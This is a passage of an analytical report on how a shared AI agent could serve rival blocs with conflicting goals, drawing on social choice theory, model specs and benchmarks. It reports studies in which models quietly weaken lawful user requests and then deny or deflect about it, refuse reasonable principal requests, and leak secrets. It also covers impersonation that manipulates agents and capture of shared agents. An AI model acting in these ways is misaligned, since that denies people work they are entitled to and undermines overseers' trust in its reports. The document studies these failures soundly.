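*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that this power requires an organiser who knows everyone's preferences, voters who accept even tiny improvements, and an unlimited number of proposals. The organiser must also introduce proposals one at a time or rely on voters not to look ahead. Under the usual parliamentary procedure, the last vote includes the status quo, so the final result has to beat it. This rule prevents the outcome in the table, but C could still propose 0, 34, 66 and win with B's support.

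Feld and colleagues also showed that it is usually harder to move a group away from the centre of its members' ideal points than towards it. They measure the difficulty with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the ideal points on either side. When the yolk is small, moving outwards takes a very long series of votes or very large swings between proposals. For three blocs, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points, so it is large when the blocs are far apart in different directions, which is when they most need protection.

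### When the agent writes the options

A shared agent that proposes the options is well placed to control the outcome, because it has learned the principals' preferences and can produce and order thousands of proposals with little compute. It could also change the outcome by accident, because adding near-copies of a proposal can change the result under rules such as Borda's. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-copies of each answer depends partly on how developers sample and filter the candidates. Whoever trains the model, writes its instructions or filters its proposals therefore has some control over the agenda. If a contractor working for A does this work, A may capture the agent even though every vote is fair.

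The blocs can check by rerunning the votes on the same options in a different order. They could also let each bloc add its own proposals, put the status quo in the final vote, and draw the order by lot. If everyone votes honestly, a random order gives each port a one-third chance of winning.

### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback gives the same one-third chances without any order of votes. Google DeepMind introduced this method, which trains a model to predict how likely a random person is to prefer one answer to another. Two policies then play a game in which each proposes an answer, and each tries to maximise the chance that people prefer its answer. The method looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

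max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π's answer beats π′'s) ]

In practice, developers train a language model against versions of itself.

In the port example, a policy that always proposes A's port wins only a third of the time against one that always proposes C's. A policy that proposes each port a third of the time can't lose on average. Against A's port, for instance, it wins with probability 1/2 when it proposes A's port, 1/3 when it proposes B's and 2/3 when it proposes C's, which averages 1/2.

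No other mix avoids losing on average to each of the three ports. To avoid losing to A's port, a policy must propose C's at least as often as B's. To avoid losing to B's, it must propose A's at least as often as C's, and to avoid losing to C's, it must propose B's at least as often as A's. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the equilibrium of this game is a maximal lottery, one that no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls them "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

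When three options form a majority cycle, a maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin of the vote between the other two, so it doesn't share outcomes in proportion to the size of each bloc.

| Principals in A, B and C | Chance of A's port | Chance of B's port | Chance of C's port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 49%, 26%, 25% | 50% | 2% | 48% |
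| 51%, 25%, 24% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, B has more principals than C but almost no chance of getting its port, because B's chance depends on the vote between C's port and A's, which is nearly tied.

### What happens under a bare majority

In the last row, A has a bare majority and gets everything. The same happens with the original two blocs and three missions. If A has 51% of the principals, A's escort beats both other missions, so the agent escorts A on every voyage, even if a joint patrol would give each bloc 0.9. Nash learning does remove one source of incoherence. Under the Borda rule, adding a near-copy of B's escort gave B the vessel, but under Nash learning A keeps it because A's escort still beats both versions.

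If the two blocs are exactly equal, every comparison ties and every lottery is a maximal lottery. With a drift penalty, the agent would keep its pretrained behavior, as it does under standard RLHF.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. They argue that the method can preserve minority preferences, because such winners become rare as the number of options grows. With three voters whose rankings are random, quadrupling the number of options roughly halves the chance of a Condorcet winner. This does little to protect a minority facing a united bloc with 51% of the principals, because that bloc's favourite is always a Condorcet winner.

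A Condorcet winner can also be a compromise. Suppose that a central anchorage is every bloc's second choice, behind only its own port. The anchorage beats each port by two to one, so Nash learning chooses it every time. If there were only two blocs and one had 51%, that bloc's port would win instead. But the rankings don't measure how good the compromise is. If each bloc values its own port at 1, the anchorage at 0.4, its next choice at 0.3 and its last at 0, then every bloc would prefer an equal lottery between the three ports, which is worth about 0.43 to each.

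### Guarantees and tests

Nash learning guarantees a limit on lost welfare, and that limit is the best possible from one comparison per person. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee holds under a drift penalty of any strength, provided that the learned policy is compared with the best policy that strays no further from the pretrained model. They add that exact copies of an option don't affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies sometimes can.

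Kim and colleagues list a stranger defect: moving an option up someone's ranking can reduce its chance of winning. Suppose each bloc has 30 principals, and another ten rank C's port first, B's second and A's third. The ports of A, B and C then have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the ten pretend to prefer A's port to B's, the chances become 20%, 40% and 40%. A's port is now less likely to win, although the ten ranked it higher. The ten also gain by lying, because their favourite becomes more likely to win and their least favourite less likely.

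Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this type on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking it to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each of several invented populations. When three people's preferences formed a cycle, the model learned to name red, green and blue each about a third of the time. With standard RLHF, the model named green every time, which was an arbitrary result of training.

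In another population, three out of five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, while the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. RLHF chose red almost every time, as the Borda rule predicts, and switched to blue when the researchers removed green. The Nash method chose blue almost every time in both cases. The researchers count this as a success for majority rule, but the two people who preferred red almost never got it. The test used only three one-word answers, so it was much easier than writing text or planning voyages.

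If a lottery chose the home port, the treaty would also have to prevent two blocs from voting together to change the odds before the draw or the result after it. Before the draw, A and B would both prefer to shift C's one-third chance to B's port. After the draw, whichever port is chosen, two blocs will both prefer another port and want to move the vessel there.

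## Ranking the principals, and what current AI agents do

If three blocs can't settle on a home port by voting, they can agree in advance on who outranks whom. With A first, B second and C third, the vessel is based in A's port, and no series of votes can move it. Most AI products already rank their principals this way. The company that trained the model sets limits. An operator (an organisation that builds a product on the model) gives standing instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by both.

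### What a ranking settles

Under a strict ranking, the agent first finds the missions A likes best. If several tie, it keeps the ones B likes best, and then does the same for C. With two blocs and the original three missions, B's wishes have no effect, because A has a single favourite. They count only where A doesn't care, such as which side of an island the vessel passes.

A strict ranking is more extreme than a large priority weight. A weighted sum favours A's escort over the joint patrol only if A's weight is more than nine times B's at *c* = 0.9, or more than 99 times B's at *c* = 0.99. A strict ranking favours A's escort whenever *c* is below 1, so at *c* = 0.99 B loses 0.99 to give A another 0.01.

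In return, ranking the blocs avoids many of the difficulties of other rules. A ranking needs no common unit of utility. It can't produce a cycle or a stalemate, it is Pareto optimal, and neither bloc gains by misreporting its preferences. It has these properties because it is a dictatorship, the kind of rule that the theorems of Arrow and Gibbard still permit.

If B signs a treaty that ranks A first, A's control of the vessel is legitimate. Whether B will sign probably depends on how often A will want the vessel. Suppose A has a convoy at sea on 30% of days and B has one every day. If A ranks first, A gets the vessel on 30% of days and B on 70%. If B ranks first, A never gets it. So both blocs may find it easier to accept a ranking that puts the less demanding bloc first, although A could then make the deal worse for B by sending out more convoys.

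The blocs could also use different rankings for different matters. Suppose A directs the first half of every voyage and B the second. Each will keep the vessel beside its own convoy during its half. If an escort for half the voyage is worth half as much as one for the whole voyage, each bloc gets 0.5, and at *c* = 0.6 both would have preferred a joint patrol.

### What developers tell their models to do

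OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI alone; nobody can override them |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user |
| Developer | The operator |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |

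Quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. The model should gather every instruction that might apply, drop any that conflict with a higher-level one, drop any that a later message at the same level contradicts, and follow the rest. If two root rules clash, it should default to doing nothing.

When two users disagree, then, the agent follows the latest message. That is sensible for one person who changes their mind, but the rule treats two opposing blocs at the user level as if they were such a person, much as reward learning treats two consistent blocs as one inconsistent officer. If A orders an escort at 9:00 and B orders one at 9:05, the vessel goes to B. If it sails at noon, both blocs will try to send the last order before then. The mission depends on the timing of the messages, which is a form of incoherence.

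The rule also can't rank requests within the same message, because it compares only the order of messages. Yang and colleagues pointed out that operators usually paste everyone's requests into a single user message.

An operator can fill the gap with a rule, such as running a joint patrol whenever the blocs disagree. Because the operator outranks both blocs, the model should follow that rule whatever either bloc asks for later. The dispute then shifts to who writes the operator's instructions. If both blocs must approve every change to those instructions, their treaty governs the agent. Otherwise, A could control the agent by influencing whoever writes them, even though A formally ranks no higher than B. OpenAI's own rules take priority over the operator's, so two states that built a shared agent on its model would both rank below a private company.

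OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule for equals probably remains.

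The revision does bring in a little preference learning. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it adds guidance on how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This matters most when an order is vague, since OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes models that fill in missing details. If B's officer types "protect the shipping" into an account whose history comes mostly from A's officers, the agent might fill in the details as A would like.

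OpenAI also limits how far a model may go beyond what people ask for. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. This limit would rule out the machine Yudkowsky imagined, which acts on what people would want if they knew more.

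Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Under the version published in January 2026, an operator can give one user authority over a project's design, for instance, and another authority over its resources. When two of an operator's instructions conflict, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one. If one standing order let the vessel enter a disputed strait and another forbade it, the vessel would stay out. Like a veto, this rule favours whichever bloc wants less done. It doesn't help the agent choose between two escorts, because neither is more cautious.

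These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Several groups have tested what models do when instructions conflict. The models tested follow written instructions and mostly don't learn anyone's preferences during use, so the results help show whether an agent can apply a rule for settling conflicts, but offer little evidence on whether it could learn the conflicting goals.

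### Following a stated ranking

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. Its simulated users have job titles, temperaments and authority levels from 1 to 10, and they give the model three kinds of task.

| Task | Example | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The chief executive orders a halt to new development and an engineer asks to continue | Higher authority wins |
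| Guarding information | A personnel director and an engineer both ask about salaries | A list of who may see what |
| Arranging a meeting | Participants reveal their free times gradually | Every required participant must be free |

Yang and colleagues fixed the users' priority weights in advance for each task. The weights amount to a strict ranking in the first task and are equal in the third. The researchers say they are testing compliance with explicit rules, and they leave how to weigh competing goals to future work.

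Even with the rules written out, the models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflicted. They also gave away more private information as conversations went on. In the meeting task, they were slow to ask for missing information or settled on a time too soon.

Unstable priorities look most like incoherence, but the scoring makes it hard to be sure. In the first task, the model lists the instructions it accepts, and its score is

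2 × (accepted instructions that are valid) / (number accepted + number valid)

Suppose A outranks B and each sends one order, so that only A's is valid. A model that accepts both orders scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. A model that obeys only B scores 0, and so does one that refuses both. The first of these zeros would be capture by B and the second would be stalemate, and the two blocs would feel very differently about them. (A second measure checks whether the model carries out the instructions it accepted.)

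The meeting task comes closest to a compromise between equals, since each required participant can veto the time. But presumably they all want the meeting to happen, so their calendars conflict more than their goals.

In some versions of the salary task, users falsely claim to have permission or impersonate someone who does. Two blocs that adopt a ranking should expect similar deception. If A outranks B, B gains nothing by lying about its preferences, but it can get its way by passing off its own order as A's. Verifying who sent an order before the model sees it, for example with a digital signature, would be safer than relying on the model to infer the sender from the wording.

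### Which line comes first

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked in *Position, Role or Label?* why models break rankings. An operator's instruction usually differs from a user's in three ways: it comes first in the input, it arrives in a special system message, and it reads like a policy. If a model ignores the instruction, any of these could be responsible. The researchers built a benchmark, WhoWins, that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model.

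Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together. In one example, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a software tool and a saved memory each require a different naming style for data fields, such as camelCase or snake_case. The model Qwen3-8B used the tool's style, although the tool would normally rank below the operator and the user. Code scored every reply, without an AI judge.

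The researchers ran 14 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from three families: Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, with up to 122 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning before the answer, which makes 26 combinations of model and mode. In all, they scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

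| How the instructions arrived | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Two conflicting lines in one message | Followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time |
| The same two lines in separate messages | Followed the first line 23% to 63% of the time |
| Two conflicting lines inside the system message | Followed the second line only 11% to 36% of the time |
| An operator's line in the system message, then a conflicting line elsewhere | Qwen models mostly followed the later line; gpt-oss mostly followed the operator when it acted |

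The first row describes the case that OpenAI's last-message rule leaves open, and also the usual way of connecting several people to one model. If a clerk pastes in the two blocs' requests in alphabetical order, A will get most of the voyages, but B would get most of them if the clerk reversed the list. The agent is therefore incoherent, although an observer who saw only the alphabetical order would suspect that A had captured it. Once A noticed the advantage, it would have a strong interest in keeping that order.

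Shuffling the requests before each voyage would remove the advantage of being listed first. If the agent follows the first request 90% of the time and each bloc comes first on half the voyages, each gets its own escort half the time. The incoherent agent would then be as fair as a coin toss, but no better at finding a joint patrol.

When the task was to call a tool or write a file, agents followed a policy less often if it came first in the system message, the operator's special channel, than if the same words came first in an ordinary user message with a label. The gap appeared in all 26 combinations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. A treaty rule placed in the system message could therefore be overridden by an order that one of the blocs sends later, which the ranking is meant to prevent.

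Laddha and colleagues also tagged instructions with priority numbers and told the models that the lower number wins. The smallest Qwen models followed this rule about half the time, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model followed it about 94% of the time without reasoning first. Reasoning helped some of the others, raising a 9-billion-parameter model from 73% to 91%. For every model, though, the data rule out 95% reliability even with two priority levels. If the vessel receives conflicting orders on 200 days a year, at 94% reliability it obeys the wrong bloc on about 12 of them.

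When the models received two conflicting instructions and followed one of them, they flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.92% of replies. The researchers searched for key phrases, so they may have missed some unusual wordings, but the true figure would have to be many times higher before a bloc could rely on the agent to report a dispute. A bloc whose instruction is ignored may never learn that there was a conflict.

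Testing the agent on two blocs may not show how it will treat three. Under a standard assumption, Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If an agent favours A over B by two to one, and B over C by two to one, then with all three present it should follow A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. Laddha and colleagues found that a ranking of sources based on pairs wasn't enough on its own to predict how models handled larger conflicts. Their forecasts improved for every model when they also accounted for the task's position among the conflicting lines.

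One of their experiments suggests another check the blocs could run. It divides three to five sources into two camps, each asking for a different option, and counts how often the larger camp's option wins. With a shared vessel, a tester could have A send the same order three times and B send its order twice. If A's extra message changes the mission, a bloc can gain control of the agent by repeating its orders.

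Other researchers have found that models respond to how official an instruction sounds. *Control Illusion*, a study cited by Laddha and colleagues, found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system message did. Another study, *Authority Bias*, found that seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers to trivia questions when a note from a "verified source" backed a wrong answer.

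It is unclear how much of this applies to stronger models. WhoWins covers none of the leading closed models of late 2026. Among the models it does cover, the larger Qwen 3.5 models were much better at following stated priorities, but the 27-billion-parameter model still followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message 89% of the time, or 83% with reasoning. The stakes were also trivial, and a model that picks a style for field names without comment might well point out the conflict if two navies gave it contradictory orders.

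### Loyalty to one side

An agent that serves opposed blocs has to deal with each while keeping the other's secrets. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, studied a simpler case, in which an agent represents one principal and talks to a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent of this kind to handle phone disputes for its customers.

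Their running example is a car sale. The seller asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent not to reveal that minimum or how keen she is to sell. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems motivated. In two turns, the agent has leaked a secret, given in to pressure and weakened the seller's position.

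Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, also checks for leaks in documents the agent drafts and for mishandling what a third party has said in confidence, as a mediator might. A sixth category catches agents that refuse the principal's own reasonable requests, since otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 core situations, each under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, one was in between, and three failed in more than half. They then tried situations written after they had finished all training. The table gives the percentage of conversations with each kind of failure.

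| Models | Refused a reasonable request: core, new | Leaked a secret: core, new |
|---|---|---|
| The better nine | 14, 9 | 12, 18 |
| The worst three | 67, 82 | 3, 1 |

The worst models kept secrets very well, but only because they refused so many requests. On a shared vessel, such an agent would refuse even orders that neither bloc objected to, and the vessel would stay in port. Models from the same company fell into both the better and the worse group, with Qwen3-32B in the better one and the newer Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one.

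The researchers tried putting seven rules in the model's instructions, and they also tried training small models to imitate a larger one that had been given such rules. With both remedies, fewer leaks meant more refusals, and the reverse. A standard form of reinforcement learning with a single reward had the same trade-off. Li and Shi think this is a structural limit, but that seems stronger than their evidence, because results from the models tested so far can't show that a better model is impossible. Several of those models are also well over a year old, including GPT-5, which failed on 93% of the new cases.

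When two blocs are opposed, an agent completely loyal to one has been captured by it, so a high score on this benchmark would not qualify an agent to serve both. Each bloc would be the principal when the agent spoke for it and the counterparty when the agent spoke for the other. An agent that simply helped whoever it was talking to would give each bloc the other's secrets.

Such leaks could hurt the bloc whose secret gets out. Suppose *c* is 0.6 and, without a deal, A would get only 0.3 per voyage from using its own ships. If B learns this, it can insist on its own escort for nearly half the voyages and a joint patrol for the rest. A still does slightly better than it would alone, so it may accept, and B gets almost 0.8 instead of 0.6 only because it knew how little A would settle for. An agent that uses Nash's bargaining rule needs this information from both blocs, so it would have to use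 each bloc's secret to choose a mission without revealing it in conversation. The choice itself might also reveal something, since B could work backwards from the deal it was offered.

### Orders changed without notice

A ranking also depends on the agent carrying out the orders it accepts. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested whether 15 models do this, including some of the strongest available in December 2026. Each model received 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a staff policy. AlShikh counted how often the model weakened or changed what the user had asked for without saying so.

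| Model | Requests silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of all 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

In legal work, the two Claude models altered about 71% of requests and the others about 20%. A treaty between two blocs is also legal work. More capable models evidently aren't always more obedient, so newer models may still show the silence that Laddha and colleagues found in smaller ones.

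Only one principal gave orders in this test, so it doesn't show what these models would do with two. But it does show why capture could be harder to detect. If A orders a full escort and the agent quietly writes a weaker order, A will suspect B, even if the agent was acting on its own judgement or on habits from its training. Asking the agent helps only partly. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's alterations, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in about 75% of cases, but in 20% it deflected, denied the change or kept its added caveats. Giving the agent A's order again without B's preferences is a more reliable check. If the agent writes the same weaker order, B didn't cause it.

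## One shared agent or one agent for each bloc

Two blocs could each build their own agent and let the two agents negotiate, instead of trusting one agent to serve them both. Neither agent would have to weigh one bloc's goals against the other's, or know both blocs' secrets. But the blocs' goals would still conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that agents that are faithful to their users will cooperate in some ways and compete in others, as people do.

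### When loyal agents produce a bad outcome

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, modelled this arrangement. In a delegation game, each principal leaves all its decisions to its own agent, and the agents' choices together determine the outcome. An agent may value outcomes differently from its principal. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe how well placed the agents are to serve their principals.

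| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| Individual capability | How much of the utility within its reach an agent gets, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely each agent's preferences match the good of the whole group |
| Collective capability | How far the agents rise above the worst result of selfish play, towards the highest total |

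High scores for individual agents don't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose blocs A and B each have a vessel commanded by a perfectly loyal and competent agent. Each agent can guard its own bloc's convoy or join a patrol against raiders. Two vessels on patrol can drive the raiders off, but a vessel guarding alone usually loses to them. If only one vessel goes on patrol, the raiders attack the convoy it left behind. Each cell below gives A's utility, then B's.

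| | B's agent patrols | B's agent guards |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent patrols** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| **A's agent guards** | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

A gets more if its agent guards, whatever B's agent does. If B's agent patrols, A gets 1 by guarding instead of 0.9 by patrolling. If B's agent guards, A gets 0.1 by guarding instead of 0 by patrolling. The same is true for B, so both agents guard and each bloc gets 0.1. More loyal or more skilful agents wouldn't help. A single agent that commanded both vessels and gave the blocs equal weight would send both vessels on patrol, and each bloc would get 0.9.

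This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Sourbut and colleagues use to prove that principals can miss out on almost everything they could have gained, even when their agents are perfectly loyal and competent.

Similar goals don't guarantee success either. Suppose each agent pledges between 2 and 100 hours to a joint patrol. The patrol lasts for the shorter pledge and is worth 1 unit per hour to each bloc, but the agent that pledged less also takes 2 units from the other bloc. The blocs' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want nearly the same thing. Yet if both agents pledge 100, either can get 101 by pledging 99. The other then does better by pledging 98, and so on until both pledge 2. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind, the traveller's dilemma, to show that almost perfect collective alignment can still lead to almost the worst outcome.

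Separate agents can escape both traps if they can make binding deals. In the first example, a fine of 0.2 for guarding would make patrolling the better choice whatever the other agent did, but someone would have to collect the fine. The blocs may not need a shared agent if they can enforce a deal like this. Otherwise, they may also struggle to hold a shared agent to its agreed weights.

### Whose gains count for more

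Sourbut and colleagues also proved that agents with perfect alignment and capability, working together perfectly, guarantee only a Pareto optimal outcome, again because utilities have no common unit. Two loyal agents could each score the missions on their own scale, ranking them exactly as their principals do, and then choose the mission with the highest total. If A's agent happens to use larger numbers, they may pick A's escort over a good joint patrol.

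Sourbut (2024), in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, calls the missing requirement calibration, meaning that the agents give the principals' gains the right relative weights. In one example, two groups of hunters catch a mammoth together, and one group gets a single steak while the other keeps the rest. Both do better than they would have done alone. Negotiation therefore still leaves open how to weight each side's gains. If the agents bargain, the weights will depend partly on what each bloc would get without a deal, known as its disagreement point.

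The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, compared with the highest total they could have had. In outline:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + failure to cooperate + miscalibration

The loss is guaranteed to be zero only if all three terms are zero. A separate result covers the gap between the best possible total and the total if every principal could have its favourite outcome at once. This gap can be large only when the principals' goals differ, and making the agents more skilled cannot close it.

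In simulations of small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited observations, because an observer may never see the better outcomes that more capable agents would have reached. Every principal in the model has its own agent, so the simulations don't directly test whether sharing one would be better.

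### Sharing instead of racing

Critch and Russell argue for a shared agent with the example of two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If the nations can't agree on what it should do, each may prefer to build its own. They could then race to develop military AI, leaving each with less time to make its system safe. Critch and Russell think everyone loses in such a race.

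Their argument applies even to states that are strictly opposed about who should control the technology. Suppose the winner of a race gets 1 and the loser gets 0, while sharing gives each state 0.5. A disaster gives both −1 and has a 30% chance of happening if they race and 10% if they share. With an even chance of winning, a state expects 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05 from racing and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 from sharing. It would prefer to race only if it were more than about 93% sure of winning, though both states could be that confident.

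*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A race makes strategic sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that is also when war and loss of control are most likely. States would therefore do better to cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether they will, because each state has a strong incentive to move ahead once the others hold back. Both could be right, since the two vessels also stayed with their convoys even though they did better on patrol.

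Sharing a system prevents a race only if the blocs stop building rival systems. A state could join the shared project, learn from it and continue its own work in secret.

### The dangers of a single agent

A shared agent also concentrates power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leans against merging Western countries' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for this reason. Its argument concerns allies, so it applies imperfectly to rivals. Rivals who share an agent would at least watch each other, but they would also have more reason to fight over it.

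The better the compromise, the less a bloc would gain by winning that fight. A bloc that secretly took control of the shared vessel would get 1 per voyage. Under the agreed policy it gets 0.9 at *c* = 0.9, but only 0.5 under strict opposition, so taking control would gain it 0.1 per voyage in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Control of very powerful systems might be worth far more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative scenario in which AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* argues that the institution governing a single dominant system would matter enormously, and that having several projects could ease much of the concern.

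Security is less clear-cut. If each system has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, then with two independent systems there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one bloc loses its secrets, but only a 0.25% chance that both do. With one shared system, both chances are 5%. A shared agent is also a more valuable target. Forethought notes that a central project could put more resources into security but might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Each bloc might also try to steal the other's secrets, and both already have legitimate access to the shared agent.

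### When a bloc should join

A bloc should join if it expects more from sharing than from having its own agent, after allowing for the chance that the terms fail. Let S be what the bloc gets if the agreed weights hold, L what it gets if the other bloc captures the agent, D what it would get with its own agent, and *q* the probability that the weights hold. The bloc should join if

*q* × S + (1 − *q*) × L > D

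D has to include any deal that the bloc's own agent could negotiate. If two separate agents could reliably agree on joint patrols, a shared agent would add little. The table is based on the assumption that a bloc gets nothing once the other has captured the shared agent.

| Value of sharing while the weights hold | Trust needed if D = 0.3 | Trust needed if D = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 50% |
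| 0.6 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% |

A bloc therefore needs more trust to join if it is strong or if the compromise is poor. But agreeing to join doesn't prove trust, since each bloc might sign because it expects to capture the agent.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why the terms might not hold. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer or stronger. Leaders and their aims also change, so an honest promise from today's government is weak evidence of what a later one will do with much more power.

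Suppose each bloc leaves a deposit of 50 units, which it loses if it takes over the vessel. At *c* = 0.6, control would bring an extra 0.4 per voyage, or 40 over 100 voyages, so the deposit is enough to deter a takeover. If improvements to the agent made every voyage ten times as valuable, control would bring an extra 400, and the deposit would no longer be enough.

The risk to its reputation may not deter a state from breaking a promise either. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when their own country gained from it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may be unable to if the state that broke it has become dominant. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about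 realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. By the same reasoning, a bloc that isn't certain could still join a shared agent if its trust passes the threshold in the table.

### Holding the agent to its terms

The blocs could write three protections into their treaty: inspection, joint control of updates and a right to leave.

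Inspectors could compare the agent's software with the version that both blocs approved, read its logs, and rerun its decisions with altered preferences. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that people can copy and modify a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and can train systems in secret. An inspector might approve one copy while a different copy commands the vessel. The blocs would also have to check the hardware aboard and control who can reach it. An inspector who sees everything the agent has learned also sees the other bloc's secrets, so a neutral inspector could help if the blocs could find one they both trusted.

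Under joint control of updates, neither bloc can change the agent without the other's consent. As with a shutdown that needs both blocs' agreement, a bloc that gains from a fault can veto the repair, and even a fault that hurts both may last for weeks while they argue over how to fix it. A preference-learning agent also changes whenever it learns, so one bloc could shift its behaviour by sending it misleading demonstrations, without touching the software. The blocs could freeze the agent's learning between approved updates, but its estimate of what they want would then go out of date.

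The right to leave limits how badly the agent can treat a bloc, but only if the bloc has a workable alternative. If B sells its own ships after joining, A can demand better terms because B would gain nothing by leaving. B could keep some ships in reserve, but that would use up part of what it saved by sharing. Software is easier to divide than a vessel because each bloc could leave with a copy, but each copy might contain what the agent had learned about the other bloc. Leaving also can't undo a decision such as blocking a strait, and a bloc can't leave if the other already controls enough to stop it.

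### Rules for agents with different owners

Blocs that choose separate agents need rules for how those agents deal with each other. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents whose owners have no authority over one another. Each agent registers and announces what it plans to do and which shared resources it will use. A coordinating program compares the plans and reports any overlap. The agents then accept or dispute each other's claims, and can pass unresolved disputes to an arbiter the owners have agreed on.

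If nobody settles the dispute before a deadline, the coordinator blocks new changes to the disputed resource. For two agents that want the same strait, this amounts to a stalemate. An agent that leaves must state whether its unfinished plans lapse or pass to another agent. The protocol also records who made each decision and what they knew at the time, so each owner can check those decisions later.

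In one test, two agents based on Claude planned overlapping changes to the same program. One wanted to fix a security flaw and the other to tidy the code, and both agreed that the security fix should go first. They had little reason to disagree, since both owners would benefit from a secure program. In another test, three agents reviewed connected pieces of code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they took turns. Qian and colleagues ran this comparison only once, and they measured speed, not whether the outcome was fair to the owners.

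MPAC leaves the hardest questions to the owners, including how an arbiter should weigh their goals. It can detect conflicts only between declared plans, so A's agent could announce a routine patrol and then shadow B's convoy. Qian and colleagues list lying agents and trust between organisations among the problems that need more work. They also assume that the coordinator behaves properly, but if A ran it, A might delay B's messages or ignore an overlap that suited A. Blocs with separate agents would still share the coordinator, so they would have to agree on who controls it.

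## Military coalitions and multinational deployments

Allied states already share headquarters, aircraft and troops while disagreeing about how to use them. A preference-learning agent that served a coalition would inherit the coalition's methods for handling disagreement. NATO's methods are among the best documented.

### Consent by silence

NATO says it makes all its decisions by consensus. This rule is a custom, and the alliance's 1949 treaty never mentions it (Swedish defence research agency FOI, 2024). Some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies disagreed over Iraq, but the proposal failed.

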